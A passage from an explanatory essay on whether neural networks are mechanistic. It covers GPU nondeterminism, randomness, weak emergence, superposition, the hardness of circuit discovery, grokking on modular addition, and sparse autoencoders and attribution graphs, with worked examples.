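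A single different token can change the rest of an answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through a model one at a time, then ran them again in batches of varying size. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then quickly diverged.

### Different chips

The same model can also give different answers on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. The software divides up the sums differently on each type of chip, and the specialised circuits for multiplying grids of numbers round differently from one generation to the next, in ways the manufacturer hasn't documented.

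In one experiment, three models ran on three types of NVIDIA chip, always choosing the highest-scoring token, with four sets of test questions. Depending on the model and the test, the output text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the questions.

These percentages are high because the two most probable tokens fairly often have similar probabilities. At about one token in a hundred, the most probable token was less than about 11% more probable than the runner-up. Moving to another chip typically changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about 6%, which is sometimes enough to reverse their order. In an answer thousands of tokens long, there are many chances for this to happen.

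Large models are often split across several GPUs, and the number of GPUs can also change the output. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran one model on the same competition maths problems using one, two, four and eight GPUs. The outputs differed between all four setups, and the model's accuracy varied by over 4%. Batch-invariant kernels don't solve this, because the GPUs still have to add up their partial results, and the order of addition depends on how many GPUs there are.

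### Live data and hidden text

An AI agent can behave differently from one run to the next even if its arithmetic is repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the seed can't keep a webpage unchanged or prevent a request to another service from timing out. If the customer-support agent looks up an order on Monday and again on Tuesday, the parcel may have arrived in between. The agent then has a different input, just as a thermometer does on a warmer day.

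Some of these changes are easy to miss. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard software for one of their models inserted the current date into the text the model received. When their tests ran past midnight, the same question became a different input, and chips that would otherwise have agreed appeared to disagree in up to 37.6% of cases. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the hardware's effect.

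### What engineers can now guarantee

Several groups worked on removing this variation in 2026. Their guarantees cover different things.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for training and inference, built for models with up to 1.6 trillion weights. Batch invariance guarantees that the output for any token is identical, to the last bit, wherever the token sits in a batch. DeepSeek reports that these kernels slow the system down very little.

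Training is harder to repeat than inference because the training program often calculates weight changes using operations that add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. The machine doesn't store that order, so restoring its complete state wouldn't guarantee the same result. Ordinary training can therefore be nondeterministic even with a fixed seed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that two training runs differing only in effects this small can produce meaningfully different models.

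DeepSeek solves this by giving each group of cores its own place to store a subtotal, then adding the subtotals in a fixed order. If the loss suddenly jumps during training, its engineers can repeat the calculation exactly to look for the cause. But fixing the order doesn't make different types of chip round in the same way.

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to provide determinism only for the requests that need it. For these requests, the server first generates tokens with fast, ordinary kernels. It then recalculates them in fixed-size blocks, so that the chip always adds the numbers in the same order. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the recalculation and continues from there.

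A request marked as deterministic gets the same output on every run if the sampling settings and seed stay the same. Other requests can still vary. In one test with eleven simultaneous requests, one of them marked as deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. The deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, produced 415 because it used slower kernels for every request. LLM-42 is a prototype, and its checks briefly delay all requests on the server. It also can't reuse calculations from earlier turns of a conversation, and it doesn't cover differences between types of chip.

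Zhang and colleagues worked on models split across several GPUs. Their kernels add numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, in the same order however many GPUs share the work. This guarantees identical results across different numbers of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues use existing batch-invariant kernels to handle changes in batch size, and they list GPU type as a separate source of variation.

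Cooper and colleagues built a system, ReproFuse, to address that source. It avoids the undocumented circuits and uses basic operations whose rounding follows a public standard. It also chooses the order of addition based only on the size of the calculation, so the order doesn't depend on the type of chip. The weighted sums, which make up most of a model's arithmetic, were identical on all three types of chip in every case they tested.

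ReproFuse doesn't cover some other steps, including attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. Across all the models and test questions, one response still differed between chips, though its final answer was the same on all three. Two tokens had tied exactly on one chip but not on the others, and Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to attention. All the chips came from NVIDIA, and exact agreement between different manufacturers' chips remains an open problem.

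Guarantees like these usually come with conditions. For example, Yang and colleagues note that the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform. They add that even updating a chip's driver can change the last bits of a result. In practice, the "complete state" of a neural network therefore includes the versions of the software it runs on.

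### Would real randomness make a difference?

Almost all of this variation has a definite cause that the user can't see, such as a seed, the number of other requests, the type of chip or the date. The order in which cores finish their work during training comes closest to real chance, though it may only reflect tiny physical differences that nobody measures.

But suppose an engineer connects a language model to a radioactive source and uses the timing of its decays to produce the number between 0 and 1. On the standard view in physics, nothing determines in advance exactly when an atom will decay. The system would no longer be deterministic, because the same state and question could lead to different answers.

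The machine would still be mechanistic in the causal sense. The engineer has replaced one physical part with another, and the rest works by the same rules. The decoder treats each number as before, so a number below 0.637 still makes the customer-support agent look up the order.

The same is true if chance affects what a machine learns. Take the machine with a single weight that starts at 0 and receives the lessons (1, 2) and (2, 2). Suppose that it now tosses a coin at each lesson, and changes its weight by the usual rule if the coin lands heads but ignores the lesson if it lands tails. When someone then gives it the number 3, there are four possible answers:

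| First toss | Second toss | Final weight | Answer to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| heads | tails | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| tails | heads | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| tails | tails | 0 | 0 |

With a fair coin, each answer has a probability of one quarter. The starting state and the lessons no longer determine the answer, but they do determine these probabilities, through a rule that never changes. Anyone who recorded the tosses could retrace every step. The coin is the only addition to the machine, and it makes the machine harder to predict.

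The timing of an atom's decay may have no cause, but everything the machine does with that decay still follows from the machine's parts and their rules. Scientists already accept mechanisms like this. For example, neuroscientists regard signalling between nerve cells as a mechanism, even though it's partly a matter of chance whether a cell releases the molecules that signal to the next one.

The decays don't depend on what the machine is doing, so their ordinary randomness is no sign that anything other than the parts and their rules controls the machine. Something else would seem to be controlling it if the decays tended to come at whatever moment produced the best answer, with no physical connection between the answer and the atoms.

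Turing used a search problem to show why a learning machine might benefit from a random element. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine could start at 51 and work upwards, but in a larger problem it might spend a very long time in a region with no solutions. Guessing at random avoids this and doesn't require the machine to remember what it has tried, though it may try the same number twice. A pseudo-random generator works about as well here as a radioactive source, so the benefit doesn't depend on true randomness.

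If only deterministic systems count as mechanistic, the radioactive source would make a computer non-mechanistic before it had learned anything. Removing the source would make the computer mechanistic again, however much it had learned in the meantime.

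## Why is a network hard to explain when every step is known?

Predicting a program and explaining it are separate problems. If a trained network reads handwritten digits well, anyone who can read can predict most of its answers without knowing how it tells a 7 from a 1. But someone who writes a program to scramble passwords can explain what every line is for and still be unable to predict what it will turn "giraffe" into without running it.

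A machine can therefore be mechanistic in the explanatory sense and still surprise everyone.

### Predicting a program without running it

Turing defied anyone to predict the replies of a program he ran on the Manchester computer. They were unpredictable only to people who hadn't seen the program's instructions. Anyone with a copy could have worked out every reply on paper, though that would have meant running the program slowly by hand.

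Some processes allow a quicker way. Take the machine with a single weight from earlier, start it at 0 and repeat the lesson (1, 2). Each lesson changes *w* to 0.9*w* + 0.2, and a little algebra shows that after *n* lessons

*w* = 2(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After 100 lessons the weight is about 1.99995, and we can calculate this without working through the first 99.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, meaning that working out the result takes about as many steps as the process itself. Proving that no shortcut exists is usually very hard, so for most programs irreducibility is a reasonable guess based on nobody having found one.

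The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a closely related idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A property of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and their starting conditions, but only by simulation. A standard example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One arrangement of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules determine that number, but every known way of finding it amounts to running the steps.

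Bedau called this emergence "weak" to distinguish it from the stronger idea that a whole has powers its parts can't account for. Weakly emergent behaviour follows entirely from the parts and their rules, so it is mechanistic in the causal sense.

A system can be hard to predict without running it even if it doesn't learn. The Game of Life is an example, although a person wrote its rules and they fit into one sentence. Training a large network is probably another, since nobody has a formula that gives the final weights without the training run. Using the trained network is easier in one respect, because a single forward pass takes a fixed number of multiplications and anyone with the weights can do them.

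It's much harder to predict what a network will do on every input. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so nobody can try them all. Turing described an even harder problem, in which a computer is given the specification of another machine and asked, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" If the machines have unlimited memory, no computer can answer every question of this kind correctly, no matter how the machines got their programs.

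### A chip with complete data

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether knowing every step a system takes is enough to work out what its parts do. They used the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and the Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, traced all the connections and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulator produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

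Jonas and Kording chose this chip because engineers already understand it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. For example, a part called an adder adds two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Many undergraduates learn this account, so Jonas and Kording could compare it with what they found using the methods of neuroscience.

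They ran the first ten seconds of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, with nobody playing. In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In 186 cases it stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and one game happened to need a particular transistor while it was starting up. A neuroscientist who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that it was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

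J. W. Brown had made a similar point in a 2014 parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and picks out the few whose only problem is the display. She finds that all of them have a damaged video card. She has learned that the display needs the card, but not how the card makes a picture.

The recordings were just as easy to misread. Some transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses of the last dot on the screen, much as some nerve cells in the eye and brain respond to light. Jonas and Kording plotted five of these transistors and knew that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the calculation. A statistical test of how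 regions influence one another identified some connections correctly and missed others. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six underlying signals, one closely followed the chip's clock and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory, but neither revealed how the chip adds.

Anyone could already predict every voltage by running the simulator, and its data had no noise or missing measurements. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods were at fault, and that more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

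Their experiment was a hard test in some ways, because they looked only at games starting up and couldn't choose which instruction the chip carried out. They thought disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. If it had only been adding, for instance, a disabled transistor that made only the third digit of each sum wrong would have pointed to one stage of the adder. They also thought a better theory would have helped, because someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can look for them.

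The chip is a very clear example of a mechanism in the explanatory sense, yet these methods failed to find its organisation. The study therefore doesn't suggest that the chip is inexplicable.

### No plan to check against

Jonas and Kording could recognise a wrong answer because the chip's designers had worked from a plan, dividing the job into modules and giving each one a purpose. People also design a trained network's layers and learning rule, but nobody decides what its individual neurons will do.

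Training also does little to make a network understandable. The loss depends on the outputs, so two sets of weights that always produce the same outputs usually have the same loss, even if an engineer would find one much harder to understand. A training program can adjust a billion weights without anyone understanding any of them, whereas a human designer has to keep a design understandable in order to finish it and correct its mistakes.

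Turing expected this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he thought the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, though even this takes a struggle. He didn't think the makers' ignorance stopped something from being a machine, since he wanted the term to include devices that work but that their engineers can't satisfactorily describe because they built them largely by experiment.

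Programmers sometimes face the same problem with ordinary software when its authors have left and nobody can find the notes. But those authors had reasons for what they wrote, and a later programmer can often guess them. There may be no such reasons to recover in a trained network.

Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, goes further and argues that training typically doesn't build an identifiable mechanism. He experimented with rows of coloured cells that change according to a table of 27 entries. He wanted a table whose pattern would die out after exactly 40 steps. He started with a table that did nothing, changed one entry at random, discarded the change if it took the pattern's lifetime further from 40, and repeated this until he succeeded. Different series of random changes led to different tables, and he couldn't see a clear procedure in any of them.

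In a related system with a target of 50 steps, Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand by putting a single exception in the right place. Random changes normally produced a more complicated solution instead. He concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results. He expects people to find some simple pockets inside trained networks, but no "general narrative explanation" of what a network does.

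His experiments show that a search can succeed without finding the solution a person would understand most easily. They are weaker evidence that the solution it does find contains no understandable procedure. The systems were tiny, and a procedure can exist even if someone looking at a diagram doesn't see it, as Jonas and Kording's experience with the chip suggests. Wolfram bases much of his argument on computational irreducibility, but the password scrambler probably has no shortcut either, and its programmer can explain every part of it. Researchers have also found recognisable procedures in some real networks, though how much of a network's behaviour these explain is a separate question.

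### Three features in two neurons

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, so we can't start explaining the network by listing a single role for each neuron. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe these "polysemantic" neurons as a major obstacle to explaining networks in terms of parts. The usual explanation for them is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

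Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to record three features, which we can call fur, wheels and leaves. The outputs of two neurons are two numbers, so we can plot them as a point on a flat sheet, with neuron 1 giving the distance across and neuron 2 the distance up. We can then give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

fur = (1, 0)

wheels = (−0.5, 0.866)

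leaves = (−0.5, −0.866)

If a picture contains fur, the neurons output (1, 0). If it contains fur and wheels, they output the sum of the two arrows, (0.5, 0.866). To keep the arithmetic simple, these two neurons pass on negative totals unchanged.

To recover the features, the next layer has one neuron for each. Each neuron multiplies the two incoming numbers by the two numbers in its feature's arrow and adds the results. For a picture of fur, the wheels neuron's sum is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5. Any two different arrows overlap by this same −0.5, and each arrow overlaps itself by 1.

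| In the picture | Neurons 1 and 2 | Fur reading | Wheels reading | Leaves reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fur | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| wheels | −0.5, 0.866 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| fur and wheels | 0.5, 0.866 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the only errors are negative, and the usual rule of replacing negative totals with zero removes them. The readings for fur alone become 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When two features are present, the rule still removes the false reading for the third, but the readings for the two present features are half as strong as they should be. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the layer gives the same output as for an empty picture.

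This arrangement works well if the features are rare. Suppose each one appears independently in 1% of pictures. If each neuron represented only one feature, the layer would have no neuron for the third and would miss it in 1% of pictures. With overlapping arrows, the readings go wrong only when at least two features appear together, which happens in about 0.03% of pictures. If each feature appeared in half of the pictures, two or more would appear together half the time, and overlapping would work poorly. Training that reduces the average error may therefore favor overlaps when features are rare.

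Neuron 1 outputs 1 for fur, −0.5 for wheels and −0.5 for leaves, so it responds to all three. An observer who sees only neuron 1 can't tell whether −0.5 means wheels or leaves, and 0.5 could mean fur with wheels or fur with leaves. The observer needs the outputs of both neurons to know which.

Disabling the neuron can mislead us too. If we set neuron 1 to zero, a picture of fur produces (0, 0) and the fur reading disappears. A picture of wheels produces (0, 0.866), and the wheels reading only falls from 1 to 0.75. The leaves reading falls by the same amount for a picture of leaves. An experimenter who checked only which features disappeared would call neuron 1 the fur neuron, much as someone might call a transistor the Donkey Kong transistor.

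In this tiny example the overlaps are large because a flat sheet has little room for arrows. A layer with many neurons has far more room. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes how networks can store extra features in directions that are nearly at right angles. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 0.03, so a network can store many features with a little interference.

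The three-feature layer has a simple explanation in terms of directions, and we knew what its arrows stood for because we drew them ourselves. With a trained network, researchers have thousands of columns of neuron outputs instead of two, and they have to discover both the arrows and what they stand for. They have developed methods for this, with mixed success.

We just built superposition into a network by hand, so it doesn't require learning either. But someone who builds it by hand can write down which direction means "wheels".

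### Searching for a circuit

Even if neurons were the right parts to look at, someone would still have to find the ones that matter for a given behaviour. A common approach is to look for a small circuit that produces the behaviour without the rest of the network. A network with 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets of neurons, which is too many to test, so a practical method has to find the circuit without testing most of them.

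Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved which versions of this search have a fast method that works on every network, where "fast" means that the time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the network's size. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks described earlier, which also form part of large language models. Many versions of the search are at least as hard as the problems called NP-complete. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

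| Question about a network | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Can some set of at most *k* neurons give the right output for this input without the others? | intractable (NP-complete) |
| Can some set of at most *k* neurons do so for every possible input? | intractable, and probably harder still |
| Can removing at most *k* neurons change the output for this input? | intractable (NP-complete) |
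| Does the output for this input survive the removal of any *k* neurons from a given group? | intractable in general, feasible if the group is small |
| Which neurons respond strongly to every example on one list and to none on another? | easy |
| Which circuit works for this input and includes at least one neuron it can't do without? | easy |

"The right output" means whatever the full network gives. Researchers can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once. To check it on every input, they may need to consider an enormous number of cases, which is partly why the second question is harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits can look correct on a set of test examples and then fail on others.

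Most of the hard questions stay hard even for networks with few layers. For many of these questions, even finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is intractable.

The last question in the table is easy to answer because it requires so little. If we remove the neurons one by one in any fixed order, the circuit works at the start, when it is the whole network, and fails by the end, so some single removal must break it. We can find such a removal by testing the circuit halfway through the order, then halfway through whichever part still goes from working to failing, and so on. With a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. The circuit just before that removal contains one neuron that it certainly needs, but it may also contain thousands that it doesn't.

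Removing neurons more patiently doesn't always fix this. Consider a toy example adapted from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026). A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. One component copies the second input, and two others both copy the first. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the three copies are 1. The two copies of the first input always cancel, so the output always equals the second input. If we remove only one of those two copies, the output is wrong whenever the first input is 1. A method that tests one removal at a time will therefore keep both, although we could remove them together without changing the output.

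These theorems are about the worst case. If NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly, as most computer scientists believe, the theorems imply that no fast method works on every network. A fast method might still work on the networks people train.

The history of training is a reason to take this possibility seriously. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a theorem that Blum and Rivest published in 1992. Given a list of labelled examples, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights would let a certain network of three neurons classify all of them correctly. Companies nevertheless train networks with billions of weights. Their training programs find weights that are good enough on data that arises in practice, without solving Blum and Rivest's problem in general.

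Useful structure can also make a hard question manageable. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied when dropping an input leaves a system's decisions unchanged. In general, checking even one input is intractable. But one of his examples was a digit classifier built as a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests. It divides each image into sixteen blocks with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion images. By comparing the tree's branches, Simas could settle the question for all of these images without checking each one. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on the 510 distinct test images, but the classifier needed fifteen to do so on all possible images.

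Hadad and colleagues got a similar result for circuits in small image-recognition networks. They used software that can prove a circuit's output will stay close to the full network's across a range of slightly altered images. For handwritten digits, an ordinary search using sample images took about a third of a second, but only 19% of the circuits it found remained accurate across the range. The search with proofs took about ten minutes, and all of its circuits remained accurate. Those circuits averaged about 16 neurons, compared with 13 for the ordinary search. One step in looking for the smallest circuit is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often complete it. The proof software can't yet be used on the largest networks, so these results leave open whether the same approach would work on a big language model.

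Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Existing search methods often disagree with one another, and the circuits they find often include neurons that do nothing useful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that if researchers swap their example images for others showing the same concept, they can get a substantially different circuit. We would expect this if the methods were stopping well short of the best answer. It might also happen if a network contained several good circuits for the same job, and then even a perfect search method wouldn't remove the disagreement.

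A smallest circuit for any behaviour always exists, because the whole network produces the behaviour and has only a finite number of subsets. The theorems are about how long it takes to find one, so a network could be mechanistic in the explanatory sense even if the search would take too long to be practical. But the smallest circuit might be nearly the whole network, which would explain very little. And a list of neurons is only the start of an explanation, particularly if each neuron responds to things as unrelated as fur, wheels and leaves.

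## How much learned behaviour has been explained in terms of parts?

Researchers have explained a few small networks almost completely, but only scattered pieces of what large language models do. Both results are relevant to whether learned behaviour is "mechanistic" in the explanatory sense. One of the most complete explanations is of a network that learned to add.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, with one layer and 512 neurons, to add modulo 113. This means that sums wrap round to 0 on reaching 113, much as a clock wraps round at 12. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. Besides ordinary neurons, it has attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another.

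There are 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. The network trained on 30% of them and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers. Nothing in its input showed that 57 comes after 56, because each number was an arbitrary symbol.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the answer wraps round at 113 because counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle *k* times and ends back at the start.

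The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, using a similar identity:

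cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when *c* equals *a* + *b*, allowing for wrapping.

We can work a smaller case by hand. Take addition modulo 5 with *k* = 1, so that each number is 72 degrees further round the circle than the last. To add 3 and 4, start with their angles. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288 degrees, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The first two identities give

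cosine of the sum = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sine of the sum = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of 144 degrees. Each possible answer then gets the cosine of the angle that remains after subtracting its own:

| Possible answer | Remaining angle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | −72° | 0.31 |
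| 4 | −144° | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is correct because 7 wraps round to 2.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency produces near ties. If *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours each score about 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. Each frequency has its near ties at different wrong answers, so the total separates the right answer from the others much more clearly. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −1.97 each.

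### Removing frequencies from the network

Finding cosines inside a network doesn't show that the network uses them. The brain-like rhythms that Jonas and Kording found in a computer chip were only by-products of its calculations. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested their account by intervening on the network.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores raised its loss sharply, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so most of what the explanation leaves out seems to have been noise that slightly hurt the network's performance.

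The researchers also intervened on the neurons. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so the neurons' outputs should matter in ten directions. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27. That is worse than the loss of about 4.73 that a network would have if it gave all 113 answers equal probability.

Most individual neurons fitted the account too. For 433 of the 512, a formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Replacing those 433 outputs with the values from the formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

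Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. This is a slight overstatement, because 79 neurons fit the formulas less well and a sum of five cosines accounts for only 95% of the variation in the scores. But the team can say what happens at each stage between the input and the answer, as Machamer and colleagues asked of a complete description of a mechanism. Training produced this mechanism without anyone designing it, so learning alone doesn't stop a machine from being mechanistic in the explanatory sense.

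Knowing the parts also helped them explain how the network learned. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the training examples and then rose suddenly, long after it had got the training examples right. Researchers call this "grokking". Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the change inside the network was gradual. For about 1,400 passes the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 it built the circular algorithm while still partly relying on memorised answers. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the next stage, when it lost the memorised answers. The training program penalised large weights, and the circular algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised list.

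The researchers acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to small networks on one task. Mathematicians already understood addition on a circle very well, so the researchers knew what to look for once they noticed the repeating patterns.

### Pizza slices and multiplication

Zhong and colleagues later named this circular algorithm the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They showed that networks can also learn other algorithms for the same task, including one they called the "pizza", and that a single network can run several in parallel, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts.

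The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. In the modulo 5 example, the average of the points for 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees, halfway between them. Doubling this gives 504 degrees, which is 144 degrees after subtracting a full turn, so the answer is again 2. But the average lies inside the circle, nearer to the centre when the two points are further apart. Its distance from the centre is 0.81 for 3 and 4, but only 0.31 for 0 and 2, which also add up to 2.

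Researchers can tell the algorithms apart by their scores. The clock's scores depend only on the sum, whereas the pizza's scores are weaker for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Both algorithms can answer every question correctly, so someone who has explained one trained network still has to check whether the explanation fits another.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out another restriction, that the mathematics of frequencies is specific to modular addition. It studies how networks learn group operations, a broader family that also includes combining one shuffle of a pack of cards with another.

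Multiplication seemed to need a less understandable algorithm, because earlier researchers had found that a network multiplying modulo a prime appeared to use all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to analysing the network with the wrong mathematics. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and found that it turns multiplication into addition.

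The trick also works modulo 5. The powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so every number except 0 is a power of 2. Multiplying 3 by 4 means multiplying 2³ by 2², which gives 2⁵. Because the powers repeat every four steps, 2⁵ is equivalent to 2¹, or 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. The exponents are called discrete logarithms. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent rather than by size, a few frequencies accounted for the network's representation, and its neurons fell into clear groups.

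Decomposing the same network differently revealed its algorithm. A failure to explain a network can therefore come from looking for the wrong parts.

Some researchers have begun to use these explanations to design networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes transformers whose design gives them less freedom to memorise, for example by limiting the geometry of their internal representations. If the circular account is right, such a network should be able to skip the long memorising phase. The same researchers tested whether the speed-up on addition carries over to multiplication.

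### Finding features in a language model

Nobody knows in advance what mathematics to look for in a language model. The model's neurons also typically respond to several unrelated things, because of superposition. Researchers therefore try to recover the features spread across the neurons, often with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to describe the first one's activity. It has a long list of possible features, each with its own arrow, or direction across the neurons. For any pattern of activity *x*, it gives each feature a strength of zero or more (*f*₁, *f*₂ and so on), multiplies each arrow by its strength, and adds up the results to rebuild *x*. In a common design, training reduces

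(distance between *x* and the rebuilt version)² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part penalises errors. The second penalises using many features, and the number *λ* sets the size of that penalty.

In the layer of two neurons whose arrows for fur, wheels and leaves were 120 degrees apart, a strength of 1 for fur exactly rebuilds the output (1, 0). So does a strength of 2 for fur, 1 for wheels and 1 for leaves, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first description and 0.4 for the second. Training therefore favours the first, which matches the idea that a picture of fur contains only fur.

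The penalty also introduces errors. If fur has strength *f*, the total loss is (1 − *f*)² + 0.1*f*, which is lowest when *f* is 0.95. The autoencoder therefore rebuilds (1, 0) as (0.95, 0). Other penalties cause less shrinkage, but researchers still find gaps between a model's activity and its reconstruction.

Training doesn't label the features either, so researchers read passages in which a feature is active and work out what the passages have in common. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sometimes began with labels from an automated system but generally found human labels more reliable.

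### From features to attribution graphs

A list of features leaves out how they interact. To study these interactions, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. It takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, so it can replace those neurons. In their version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Replacing all the neurons in a language model with transcoder features gives a "replacement model" that is easier to study.

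The replacement only approximates the original. In tests on a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. These tests were harder than average because they left out tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence.

When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make up the difference between the two models, and they copy the original model's attention for that prompt. The outputs then match exactly, but the corrections guarantee this, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way inside.

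The researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show how features affect one another and the output on one prompt. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight between the two features. If two features with activities of 2 and 1 connect to a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the arrows have strengths of 1.0 and −0.3, and the third feature receives a total of 0.7.

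Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the less important ones, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by 90% and the behaviour explained by 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people group similar features together by hand.

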